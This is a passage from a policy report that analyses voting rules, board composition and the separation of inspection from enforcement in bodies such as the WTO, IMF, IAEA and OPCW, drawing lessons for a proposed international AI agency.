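The WTO has 166 members and makes nearly all its decisions by consensus, which means a measure passes if no member present formally objects. Its founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have almost never held one.

Dispute rulings are the main exception. Before 1995, members could adopt a ruling only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule, and members now adopt a ruling unless everyone present agrees to reject it. They have never rejected one, because the winner would have to agree too. Reverse consensus therefore gives a panel of experts the final say unless somebody appeals. The United States found another way to obstruct the system, by blocking appointments to its appeals court. The drawback of reverse consensus is that members have no practical way to stop a ruling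 that most of them consider badly wrong.

Negotiations still require ordinary consensus, and their record is poor. The Doha Round, broad trade talks that began in 2001, never produced the general agreement it was meant to. Members have since reached narrower agreements, notably on customs procedures and fishing subsidies. Their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended with no overall declaration and no agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). It did adopt some smaller decisions, on subjects including fisheries subsidies and small economies, according to China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM).

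The clearest loss was a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. WTO members had repeatedly extended the ban over 28 years, but each extension needed consensus. The United States wanted a long extension, at first a permanent one, and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Both governments were therefore willing to keep the ban for the next two years, but it lapsed. It was still lapsed in October, when a two-day General Council meeting ended without a decision on the ban or on proposed reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The same disagreement would have kept the ban in place if it had been set to continue until members agreed to end it.

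Third World Network, an advocacy group, blamed the United States and wrote that the conference had shown "how effectively a single member can prevent" results. But when a decision requires consensus, both sides of a dispute are blocking it, so observers can usually blame the side they favor less.

Consensus can even stop members from making rules that bind only themselves. A large group of WTO members wanted to add an investment agreement to the organization's rulebook, but this requires the consent of every member, including those who would not join the agreement. India blocked the attempt in Yaoundé (Kanth, 2026, *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues; IFDA bid blocked*).

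Another group, of 67 members, went ahead with an agreement on electronic commerce under interim arrangements. By July the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning its standing within the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States criticised the WTO's Director-General for accepting the deposit of the agreement, while the European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The dispute shows a weakness of consensus as a check on an agency's head. When members can't reach a decision, the head may have to make it, and the members then can't agree on whether she was entitled to.

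IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future* suggests, more optimistically, that the electronic commerce agreement may leave the trading system better off than before the conference. Agreements among only some countries work for trade because those countries can gain from lowering barriers among themselves, but they are much less suited to a halt on dangerous AI, since one country outside the group could defeat its purpose.

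WTO members show little interest in giving up consensus. Decision-making is one of four subjects in their reform talks, but the proposals under discussion in October, from China, India and Britain, dealt with the role of smaller groups and flexibility for members of differing capacities, according to the WTO (2026). In a paper on the lessons of Yaoundé, Cameroon took care not to question consensus but complained that most ministers leave after about two days, before it is time to make decisions, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). On 30 November the Director-General told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

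Consensus is only partly to blame for this. The members disagree about farm subsidies, industrial policy and American tariffs, and a majority vote would not have changed their minds. A government that loses such a vote may also ignore the result. But the voting rule deserves much of the blame for the lapse of the ban on digital duties, since the two main opponents both wanted the ban to continue for a while.

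### Double majorities in the European Union

For most legislation in the Council of the European Union, Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union requires the support of at least 55% of member states, now 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. (The state threshold is higher for some proposals that don't come from the Commission.) Any thirteen states can therefore block a law, even the thirteen smallest, which have only about a tenth of the population. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and has more than 35% of the population.

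The four-state requirement matters because Germany, France and Italy together have well over 40% of the EU's population, so their governments could otherwise block any law that the other 24 wanted. The rule makes them persuade at least one more government, which is a small obstacle. An AI agency could use a similar rule to prevent its two or three strongest members from blocking decisions on their own, if those members agreed to join on such terms.

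Ministers seldom use the rule to outvote one another. Counts of the Council's published votes since the 1990s have usually found that most laws, often around four fifths, pass with no votes against. Diplomats keep bargaining until they have met enough objections, and a minister who knows he can be outvoted has good reason to settle early for a concession instead of waiting, as he would have good reason to do under consensus. The published votes probably understate disagreement, though, because a minister who expects to lose may prefer not to publicize his defeat at home.

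This record comes from governments that deal with one another every week on hundreds of subjects, so a government that loses a vote on fishing can hope to win one on farming. An AI agency would make fewer decisions, and a state that lost a vote on its largest AI developer might never get anything comparable in return. The EU still requires unanimity on sensitive matters such as foreign policy and taxation, although its members have bypassed this requirement in emergencies.

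### The IMF's 85 per cent

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives its members votes mainly in proportion to their financial contributions. A simple majority settles most questions. The most important decisions, such as changing members' contributions or amending the founding treaty, need 85% of all votes, and amendments also need the support of three fifths of the members. Opponents with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block these decisions. The United States has about 16.5% and no other country has half as much, so only the United States can veto them alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have a little over 14%, just short of what they would need to block a decision.

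The American veto at the IMF delayed one reform for five years. In December 2010 the fund's governors approved a package that would double members' contributions and shift a little voting power from rich countries to emerging economies. It could not take effect without American ratification, and Congress did not agree until December 2015, although nearly every other government had accepted it.

The 85% threshold was chosen deliberately. Treaty amendments originally needed 80% of the votes, and members raised the requirement in 1978, when the American share was on course to fall below 20%, which would have ended the American veto. Anyone setting a supermajority for weighted votes should therefore check which members could block a decision alone. In an AI agency with votes in proportion to computing power, an 85% rule would probably give the United States and China a veto each, while other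 members would need partners to block a decision.

### Whom a veto protects

The IMF's example suggests that high thresholds protect strong members, at least where votes carry different weights, though people often defend them as protection for weak ones. Even when every state has the same formal veto, a strong state can use it more freely, because a small country that blocks a decision may lose aid, trade or military support. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) makes this argument about trade. It argues that the United States and Europe used their market power to shape the bargains, and that consensus mainly made the results look legitimate. High thresholds also make existing rules harder to change, and strong states probably wrote those rules.

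Some states do resist pressure under consensus rules. Brazil refused to give way to the United States in Yaoundé, and India blocked an agreement with many supporters. Srivastava (2026), a former Indian trade official, argued in *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* that India had helped to defend the consensus system, but warned that it should avoid standing alone. Majority voting is also risky for small states, because a rich government can offer several of them money or security for their votes. But India and Brazil are large, so their success is weak evidence that Laos or Malawi could do the same. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a veto and act as one bloc, which would at least spread the pressure.

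They also consider the case for letting a supermajority overrule a single powerful state, as a defence against concentrated power. States might accept such a rule if they didn't know which of them it would restrain. Buchanan and Tullock relied on that uncertainty, but it is mostly missing in AI, because the United States and China know they are the states the others would want to overrule.

For a country with a small AI industry, the default outcome when governments disagree may matter more than having a veto. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either Washington or Beijing can stop a university in Brazil from starting a medium-sized training run. If both had to refuse to block the run, the university would need only one of them not to object. The same two governments would still decide, but their rivalry would help the university.

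## How seats on a governing board are divided

Whether a two-thirds rule protects a small state depends on which other states have seats on the board. Founders of treaty organisations have tried to balance their boards in three main ways. They may reserve seats for the states most advanced in the technology and fill the rest by region, sort members into interest groups that can each block a decision, or require two majorities, such as a majority of countries and the support of countries that contribute most of the money.

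### Reserved and elected seats at the IAEA

Under the IAEA statute, two bodies fill the 35 seats on the Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22 states, mostly by region, for two-year terms. An elected state cannot be re-elected for the next term, but the board can designate the same state every year, so the main nuclear powers have effectively permanent seats.

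The statute doesn't say how to measure which states are most advanced, so the board's members decide, and they mostly designate themselves. For two decades they designated South Africa as the leading state in Africa. In 1977 they chose Egypt instead because of apartheid, although South Africa's nuclear industry was well ahead. Many people would approve of that reason, but the board could also depart from the technical test for bad reasons.

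Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* requires a two-thirds majority for some, including approving the budget, appointing the Director General, reopening a matter within four months and changing the rules. If all 35 members vote, two thirds means 24, so the thirteen designated states could together block any candidate for Director General but not a compliance finding, which the 22 elected members could pass by simple majority.

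### The enlargement of 1999

In 1957, 23 of the IAEA's 60 members sat on its board. The agency now has about 180 members, and fewer than one in five has a seat. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) traces the attempts to change this. Five African and Asian states asked for more elected seats in 1977, and the members then consulted one another for 22 years. In 1984, during these talks, the board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a designated seat for China.

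In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats. Five of the eight new seats would be designated and three elected, so the designated share would rise from 37% to 42%. This result is odd because the campaign began as a demand for more elected members. It fits Belgium's 1985 warning to the board that no revision could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of votes that can defeat a two-thirds decision.

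The amendment has still not taken effect. One of its two conditions is that two thirds of all members accept it, but only 68 of the required 120 had done so by June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). As new members joined, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an average of four every three years. Lately only about one member a year has accepted the amendment, so at these rates the shortfall will keep growing.

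Mayhew finds that developing countries have mostly pressed to enlarge the board, while developed countries have mostly resisted. The list of states that have accepted the amendment fits this pattern poorly. About forty of the 68 are European and only eight are African. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it. Many governments that complained about the board have evidently not ratified the amendment, perhaps because some now think it is out of date.

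The other condition is that the board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90% of the votes cast, a list that assigns every member to a region. No list exists that members are willing to discuss openly, and the main obstacle has been where to place Israel. In 1998 the Arab members said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. Slovenia proposed the 90% rule the following year, and it reassured them because four votes on the present board would be enough to defeat a list. The rule helped the amendment pass the conference, but it is now one of the main reasons the amendment may never take effect.

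Regional groups also decide whom to admit, and a state without a group can't win an elected seat. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than thirty years. In 2025 it announced that it would run for a Far East seat against the Philippines, which was apparently next in turn. After hurried talks, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan. Twelve members still belong to no group. If an AI agency elected its board in the same way, a government's neighbours could shut it out without the agency itself making any decision.

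### Chambers at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The *1994 Agreement on Part XI*, which rewrote the mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, groups most of the 36 members of the Authority's Council into four voting chambers.

| Chamber | Seats | Votes that block an ordinary decision |
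|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same metals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states | 6, plus the developing states among 18 regional members | More than half |

Rich countries that hold regional seats belong to no chamber, so their votes count only towards the total. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision on a matter of substance needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one chamber can still defeat it. For example, if 33 members voted for stricter environmental checks and three of the four mining investors voted against, the proposal would fail despite having 92% of the votes.

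The agreement reverses this protection for mining plans. When the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If 34 members vote to reject a plan but two of the four investors support it, the plan goes ahead because there is no majority against it in the investors' chamber. A plan also goes ahead if the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days. The experts, who decide by simple majority, therefore have more influence over a mining plan than most of the governments on the Council.

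These rules seem to have had little direct effect on the disputes of 2025 and 2026. The main dispute was over a code for commercial mining, which the Law of the Sea Convention requires the Council to adopt by consensus. A single objector could therefore block it, which would otherwise take a chamber. In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*). A year later it again failed to finish the code (Mongabay, 2026, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*).

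Delay can also help those who want to mine. Once a state asks for the code on behalf of a company that wants to mine, the Council has two years to complete it. After that, the Council must consider a pending application even without a code. Nauru made such a request in 2021. More than 40 governments support a moratorium, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but they could not reject a plan that the experts had recommended without a majority among the mining investors as well.

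The company most likely to test this, The Metals Company of Canada, applied to the United States for permission instead. The Authority opened an inquiry into two of the company's subsidiaries, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). While the Council was meeting in July 2026, the Law of the Sea tribunal issued an interim order concerning one of them, Nauru Ocean Resources. Many Council members said the inquiry was separate from the subsidiary's request to extend its exploration contract, and the Council granted the extension (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The *1994 Agreement on Part XI* left the Council little choice, because it requires an extension when a contractor has tried in good faith to do the work but has been prevented by circumstances beyond its control.

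The agreement also reserves a permanent seat in the chamber of consumers, a small group with a veto, for the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force in 1994. That state, the United States, has never joined despite the offer, and thirty years later it was preparing to license seabed mining on its own.

### Two majorities at once

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its council has 32 members: 16 represent developing countries, 14 represent developed countries, and 2 represent the former communist states of Europe and Central Asia. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of both 60% of the participating countries and countries that have given 60% of the money.

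Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that there are 180 participants and 140 of them, or 78%, support a proposal to move spending from climate projects to clean water. If a few large donors that have given 45% of the money oppose it, the supporters can have given at most 55%, so the proposal fails the count by contributions. Large donors also need support from other participants. Fifty rich countries that had given 90% of the money would still need 58 others to reach 108, which is 60% of the participants.

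The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and a fund helps developing countries carry it out. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, two thirds means ten votes, so the equal division of seats already requires either group to win at least three votes from the other. The requirement for a majority within each group raises that minimum to four, so it changes the result only when a proposal has all seven votes from one group and three from the other.

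The same double majority matters far more in the full meeting of the protocol's parties, where developing countries make up almost three quarters of the membership and could otherwise reach two thirds alone. Under the original protocol of 1987, the second test for tighter controls was support from states responsible for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users the most say over their own limits. In 1990 the parties replaced this test with majorities of both groups.

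### Evidence that balance matters

Nobody can observe what these boards would have decided under different rules. Both environmental funds almost never hold formal votes, so the double majority can have affected decisions only by leading members to soften proposals or not make them. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the parties had agreed on the fund, but they wanted both the money and a say in how it was spent, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

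The make-up of the IAEA's board affected at least one recorded decision, the 2009 election of its Director General. In March, the Japanese candidate, Yukiya Amano, fell one vote short of two thirds, according to Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. Most of his support came from industrialised countries, while many developing countries preferred a South African, Abdul Minty. Amano won in July with 23 votes, which was enough only because one abstention had lowered the requirement from 24. A board with a few more elected members might well have chosen someone else.

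There is better evidence that a seat benefits the state that holds it. Kaja and Werker found in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (2010) that developing countries received about twice as much from the Bank's main lending arm while they served on its board. Since that board rarely votes, the advantage probably comes from informal influence. Kuziemko and Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held one of the council's two-year seats, and rose most in years of important diplomatic events. The most likely explanation is that the United States was paying for votes.

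A poor state elected to a short term on an AI agency's board would have a vote worth buying and little time to profit from it. Regional seats may still be worth having, but they would restrain rich members less than the number of seats suggests.

### Who the groups would be for AI

The founding countries in Forethought's proposal include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all matter to chip production. But none of the three published drafts divides a board into chambers by interest, so what follows is only an illustration.

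A board of twenty might have four states with frontier developers, six from the chip supply chain and ten that only use AI. Under the Seabed Authority's ordinary rule, a decision would need two thirds of the votes, and a majority of any group could block it. If all sixteen states in the two larger groups voted to make the leading developers share their best models with every member, and three of the four frontier states objected, the proposal would fail with 80% support. This veto would protect the frontier states from a majority that wanted to take their technology, but it would also let them block a halt to dangerous training in one of their own countries. It is therefore much better suited to decisions about general rules than to compliance findings.

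If the United States and China were the only frontier states, the wording of the voting rule would determine whether either could block a decision alone. Either could under a rule like that of the Montreal Protocol's fund, which requires a majority of each group to support a decision. Under the Seabed Authority's rule, a group blocks a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it, so the two would have to object together.

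Sorting the members into groups would be difficult too. The United States and China would also qualify for the supply-chain group. The Seabed Authority sensibly lets a state qualify for several groups but represent only one. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state and China would hardly accept it as an equal member. The WTO admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agency might do something similar. The ten user states would have little in common beyond their lack of a large AI industry. Some would want cheap access to powerful models, while others would want protection from them.

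Dividing seats by a measure such as each country's computing power might not prevent these quarrels, judging by the IAEA's experience. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six ways to share out seats, based on the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. Mayhew recounts that the group concluded it was futile to rely on any single factor. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on which factors should count, but not on how much weight each should have.

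Any list of important states will also go out of date. The IAEA's original statute set aside two seats for uranium producers, to be filled from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Belgium had argued that without the producers there would be no agency. Members abolished those seats in 1973, after only sixteen years, and the chip industry changes faster than uranium mining did.

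## Keeping inspection apart from enforcement

A governing board consists of governments, which have allies to protect and rivals to embarrass no matter how the seats are divided. Most inspection treaties therefore leave fact-finding to professional staff and give those staff no power to punish anyone.

### Four steps from suspicion to penalty

Suppose a data centre has used far more electricity than its declared work would need. Inspectors first collect facts such as what the chips were doing and for whom. Somebody must then judge whether this broke the treaty, which can be hard even when nobody disputes the facts, because a training run may fall under an exemption. If there was a breach, somebody chooses the penalty, perhaps a ban on selling chips to the country. Customs officers and banks then carry it out.

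Designers have several reasons for giving inspection and enforcement to different bodies. An inspector who has spent a year on a case may want it to end in a conviction, so he is easier to trust if someone else decides the verdict. A state is more willing to admit inspectors who can't fine it. When the bodies are separate, a government that wants to use the agency against a rival needs the help of people it doesn't control. Outsiders can also compare the inspectors' report with the board's later decision.

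Separating inspection from enforcement also causes delay and makes it more likely that nothing happens. Suppose that a penalty requires four bodies to agree, and that each independently has a 0.3 probability of acting on a malicious accusation and a 0.8 probability of acting on a sound one. A malicious accusation would then lead to a penalty less than 1% of the time, but a sound one would do so only 41% of the time. Real bodies are much less independent, since they usually rely on the same inspectors' report and the same governments may sit on several of them.

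| Step | IAEA | Chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | European Commission, competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect facts | Inspectors | Inspectors | Commission officials |
| Judge compliance | Board of Governors | Council or full membership | The commissioners |
| Choose a penalty | Mainly the UN Security Council | Full membership or Security Council | The commissioners |
| Carry it out | Member states | Member states | The Commission, through national authorities if a company won't pay |

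The IAEA's board can impose a few penalties itself. It can cut off technical help and ask for the return of nuclear material the agency has supplied. These penalties matter little to a country with its own enrichment plants.

### Iran and the finding of June 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full account of uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran. His report of 31 May 2025 concluded that three of the sites had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also found "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the report described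 some of Iran's behaviour as contrary to its obligations but did not find the country in non-compliance.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards*, 2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it.

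The IAEA board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), shows how much can change between fact-finding and the board's decision. It cites the old secret programme and Grossi's inability to give an assurance that Iran's nuclear work was exclusively peaceful, but omits his finding, from the same report, that there was no credible sign of a current programme. A reader who saw only the resolution would be much more alarmed than one who also read the report. The board published the two together, so anybody could notice the omission. This is probably the most useful thing that separate fact-finding achieved in the affair.

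The board had also influenced the inspectors' work by deciding what to ask for. RUSI accepts that Iran's complaint about politics may have some merit with regard to the board, because the Western sponsors both requested the report and drafted the verdict. It finds the complaint unconvincing with regard to the inspectors, whose concerns about Iran had persisted under several heads of the agency.

### The strikes

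Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the day after the vote, and the United States soon joined. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, told Grossi that Israel had used the resolution as "a final pretext", according to Dawn. Grossi had by then told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and the head of Iran's nuclear programme accused him of helping Israel by procrastinating, Rudaw reported.

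The vote alone can't have caused the attack, since an operation of that size takes more than a day to prepare. According to RUSI, Israel cited its own intelligence and did not rely on the inspectors. The finding may still have affected the timing, or made the attack easier to defend abroad. Before the vote, the Arms Control Association had warned that a censure during American talks with Iran would look like a provocation and might raise the risk of conflict. The response it expected, though, was for Iran to expand its nuclear work or reduce cooperation.

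Iran announced a new enrichment site in response to the IAEA resolution, according to DW, and after the strikes on its nuclear sites its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. RUSI thought other governments might conclude that openness towards inspectors helps an enemy choose targets. They might hesitate to declare data centres to an AI agency for the same reason.

### Fifteen months to reach the Security Council

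Under the IAEA's statute, the board is supposed to report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In June 2025 it postponed the report, saying it would address the "timing and content" later. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four sponsors, calls the duty mandatory and lists the meetings at which the board failed to carry it out, in September and November 2025 and March and June 2026. The sponsors describe this as patience, but it was also a choice about penalties, which the statute does not obviously allow the board to make at that point.

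| Board vote | Effect | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding and demanded information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The delay did not improve access to the bombed sites. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reported that inspectors and Iran had agreed on a way to resume work there, but Iran cancelled the agreement after another critical resolution in November 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The June resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), regretted Iran's failure to put matters right over the previous year but again held back the report. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its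 dues, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

The same three countries voted against the report in September. China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that military strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Baghaei said that the attacks had caused the supposed violations themselves, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That can't be true of the original finding, which the board made before the attacks and which concerned years of unanswered questions. The attacks better explain the lack of access since then, although the sponsors said in November that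 Grossi saw no technical obstacle to a visit.

Grossi told the board that the lack of information and access was "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors no longer know how much of it survives. In October he told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

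Baghaei also complained that about a third of the board had opposed the September resolution or withheld support. The IAEA ignores abstentions when it counts votes. If a compliance finding had instead needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, all three resolutions would have failed, the last by a single vote. That stricter rule would have blocked a finding that Iran considers political but that the inspectors' report largely supported.

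### What happened at the Security Council

The Security Council has imposed no new penalty since the report. On 10 September, the day after the board's vote, Russia's envoy said that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran to be reimposed "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Western governments hold that the old UN sanctions returned in 2025, which Russia and Iran deny. A week after the envoy's statement, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored those sanctions. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). When the Security Council discussed the report in October, Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran*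 (2026) by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

In 2006, under the same procedure, the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. The Council then passed several rounds of sanctions. The rules were the same in 2026, but Russia and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, had changed sides.

By late November 2026 the inspectors had made no progress in finding the missing uranium. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant, and the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the interruption would be blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026).

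### What the separation prevented

The separation did protect Iran from the agency. Neither Grossi nor the 19 governments that found Iran in non-compliance could punish it. If the report had been false, Iran's reputation would have suffered, but it could still have tried to persuade the Security Council. Because Grossi's job was only to report the facts, he could also say that he had no proof of a weapons effort without contradicting any verdict of his own, though this was unwelcome to the governments that had just bombed Iran.

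Separating inspection from enforcement gave Iran no protection from the agency's members. The United States sponsored the finding against Iran on 12 June and bombed Iranian sites ten days later. Russia and China opposed Iran's accusers at the agency in Vienna and vetoed their proposal at the Security Council in New York. Formally, different bodies judged and punished, but the same few governments sat in both, and two states bypassed the procedure by using force.

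Separating the two bodies therefore protects well against a rogue inspectorate but poorly against a powerful member. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does little to restrain such a member, since a state that bombed a data centre under its terms would itself collect the facts, judge them, choose the penalty and carry it out. A treaty could at least state that a compliance finding alone never authorises force. Such a clause probably would not have stopped Israel, but it would prevent an attacker from credibly claiming to act for the agency.

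The delay would also matter more for AI, because a developer could finish a large training run in a fraction of the fifteen months between the finding against Iran and the report to the Security Council. If an AI agency can order a short pause before the verdict, another body should decide whether the pause continues.

### Intelligence services inside an inspectorate

Separating inspection from enforcement does little good if some of the inspectors work for another employer. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid as much as it could, so the commission needed intercepted messages, aerial photographs and people who could interpret them. Governments supplied all of these, and they also supplied and paid most of the staff.

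In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes two operations that people often confuse. The American government confirmed that in the first it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio traffic of the Iraqi security services. The Washington Post reported that March that in the second the United States had eavesdropped without the commission's knowledge and gathered information unrelated to the commission's mandate. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the two men who had led the commission, Rolf Ekéus and Richard Butler, denied knowing about it. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly.

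If the report was right, the undisclosed operation was plainly an abuse, but the known one is harder to judge. Iraq's security services both concealed weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercept that helped inspectors decide where to look could also help someone kill Saddam. Once a government has the recording, no rule about the purpose of the interception can remove that second use.

The commission's inspections had already stopped when American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998, and they never resumed. The Arms Control Association wrote that the spying reports might have fatally damaged the commission's credibility. The scandal gave Iraq a good argument for refusing inspectors, although Iraq had already been obstructing them for years.

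A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Blix's staffing plan, published by the UN (2000), made most of the staff UN employees, who may not seek or receive instructions from any government. The UN paid them with money from Iraq's oil exports, through an account that Baghdad did not control. Oil money had already covered part of the old commission's running costs, so the larger change was that inspectors were no longer paid by their own governments. Blix also had to consult a group of outside commissioners and report to the Security Council every three months, according to the UN. He still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the inspectors give none in return.

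Rice (2000) reported in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* that surprise inspections survived the change. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless published an analysis criticizing the new rules as better suited to supervising Blix than to controlling Iraq. The criticism was reasonable in 2000, but later events supported Blix. His teams worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain then invaded, and American investigators later found no stockpiles either. The independent inspectors' findings were more accurate than those of the intelligence services but did not change the decision to invade.

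An AI agency would have even more trouble finding independent staff. Most people who can identify the purpose of a large training run work for a handful of companies, chiefly American and Chinese, or for intelligence agencies. Borrowing them would be quick and cheap, but it would repeat the arrangement that ruined the first Iraq commission. Paying them from the agency's own budget would help, but an engineer who expects to return to a former employer in two years would still have a reason to please that employer.

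### Who may name the culprit

For several years, OPCW inspectors could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but not who had done it. In 2015, the Security Council authorized a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to their own secretariat, exceeding the 71 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

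Russia, Syria and others argued that this overstepped the organisation's role. They said that the convention had created a technical body, that naming a guilty party was a matter for the Security Council, and that members who wanted a new power should have amended the treaty. Supporters replied that the full membership must promote compliance with the convention and may decide any question within its scope. They also considered the identity of an attacker a factual question like any other.

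Who used a chemical weapon is a question of fact, but the answer also settles whether a member broke the convention. The convention forbids its members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so once inspectors say that a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, governments have little left to judge. The 2018 decision therefore moved much of that judgment to the secretariat. The members instructed the officials to take on this work, so it would be misleading to call it a seizure of power by officials. The complaint is stronger against the majority, which used an ordinary vote to make a change that might have failed as an amendment.

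The members still decided on penalties. The new team published its first findings in April 2020, on attacks in 2017 that it attributed to the Syrian air force. It used a standard of "reasonable grounds", lower than a criminal court's, and did not claim to be a court. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. They would probably have struggled to get enough votes without the attribution, but requiring a separate vote meant that a few investigators could not take away Syria's rights by themselves.

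The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this quarrel by deciding in advance whether the secretariat may say who trained a dangerous model. If inspectors find such a model on a rented server, identifying who trained it will be urgent, and a secretariat without clear authority to do so will either stay silent or be accused of exceeding its mandate.

### The European Commission as investigator and judge

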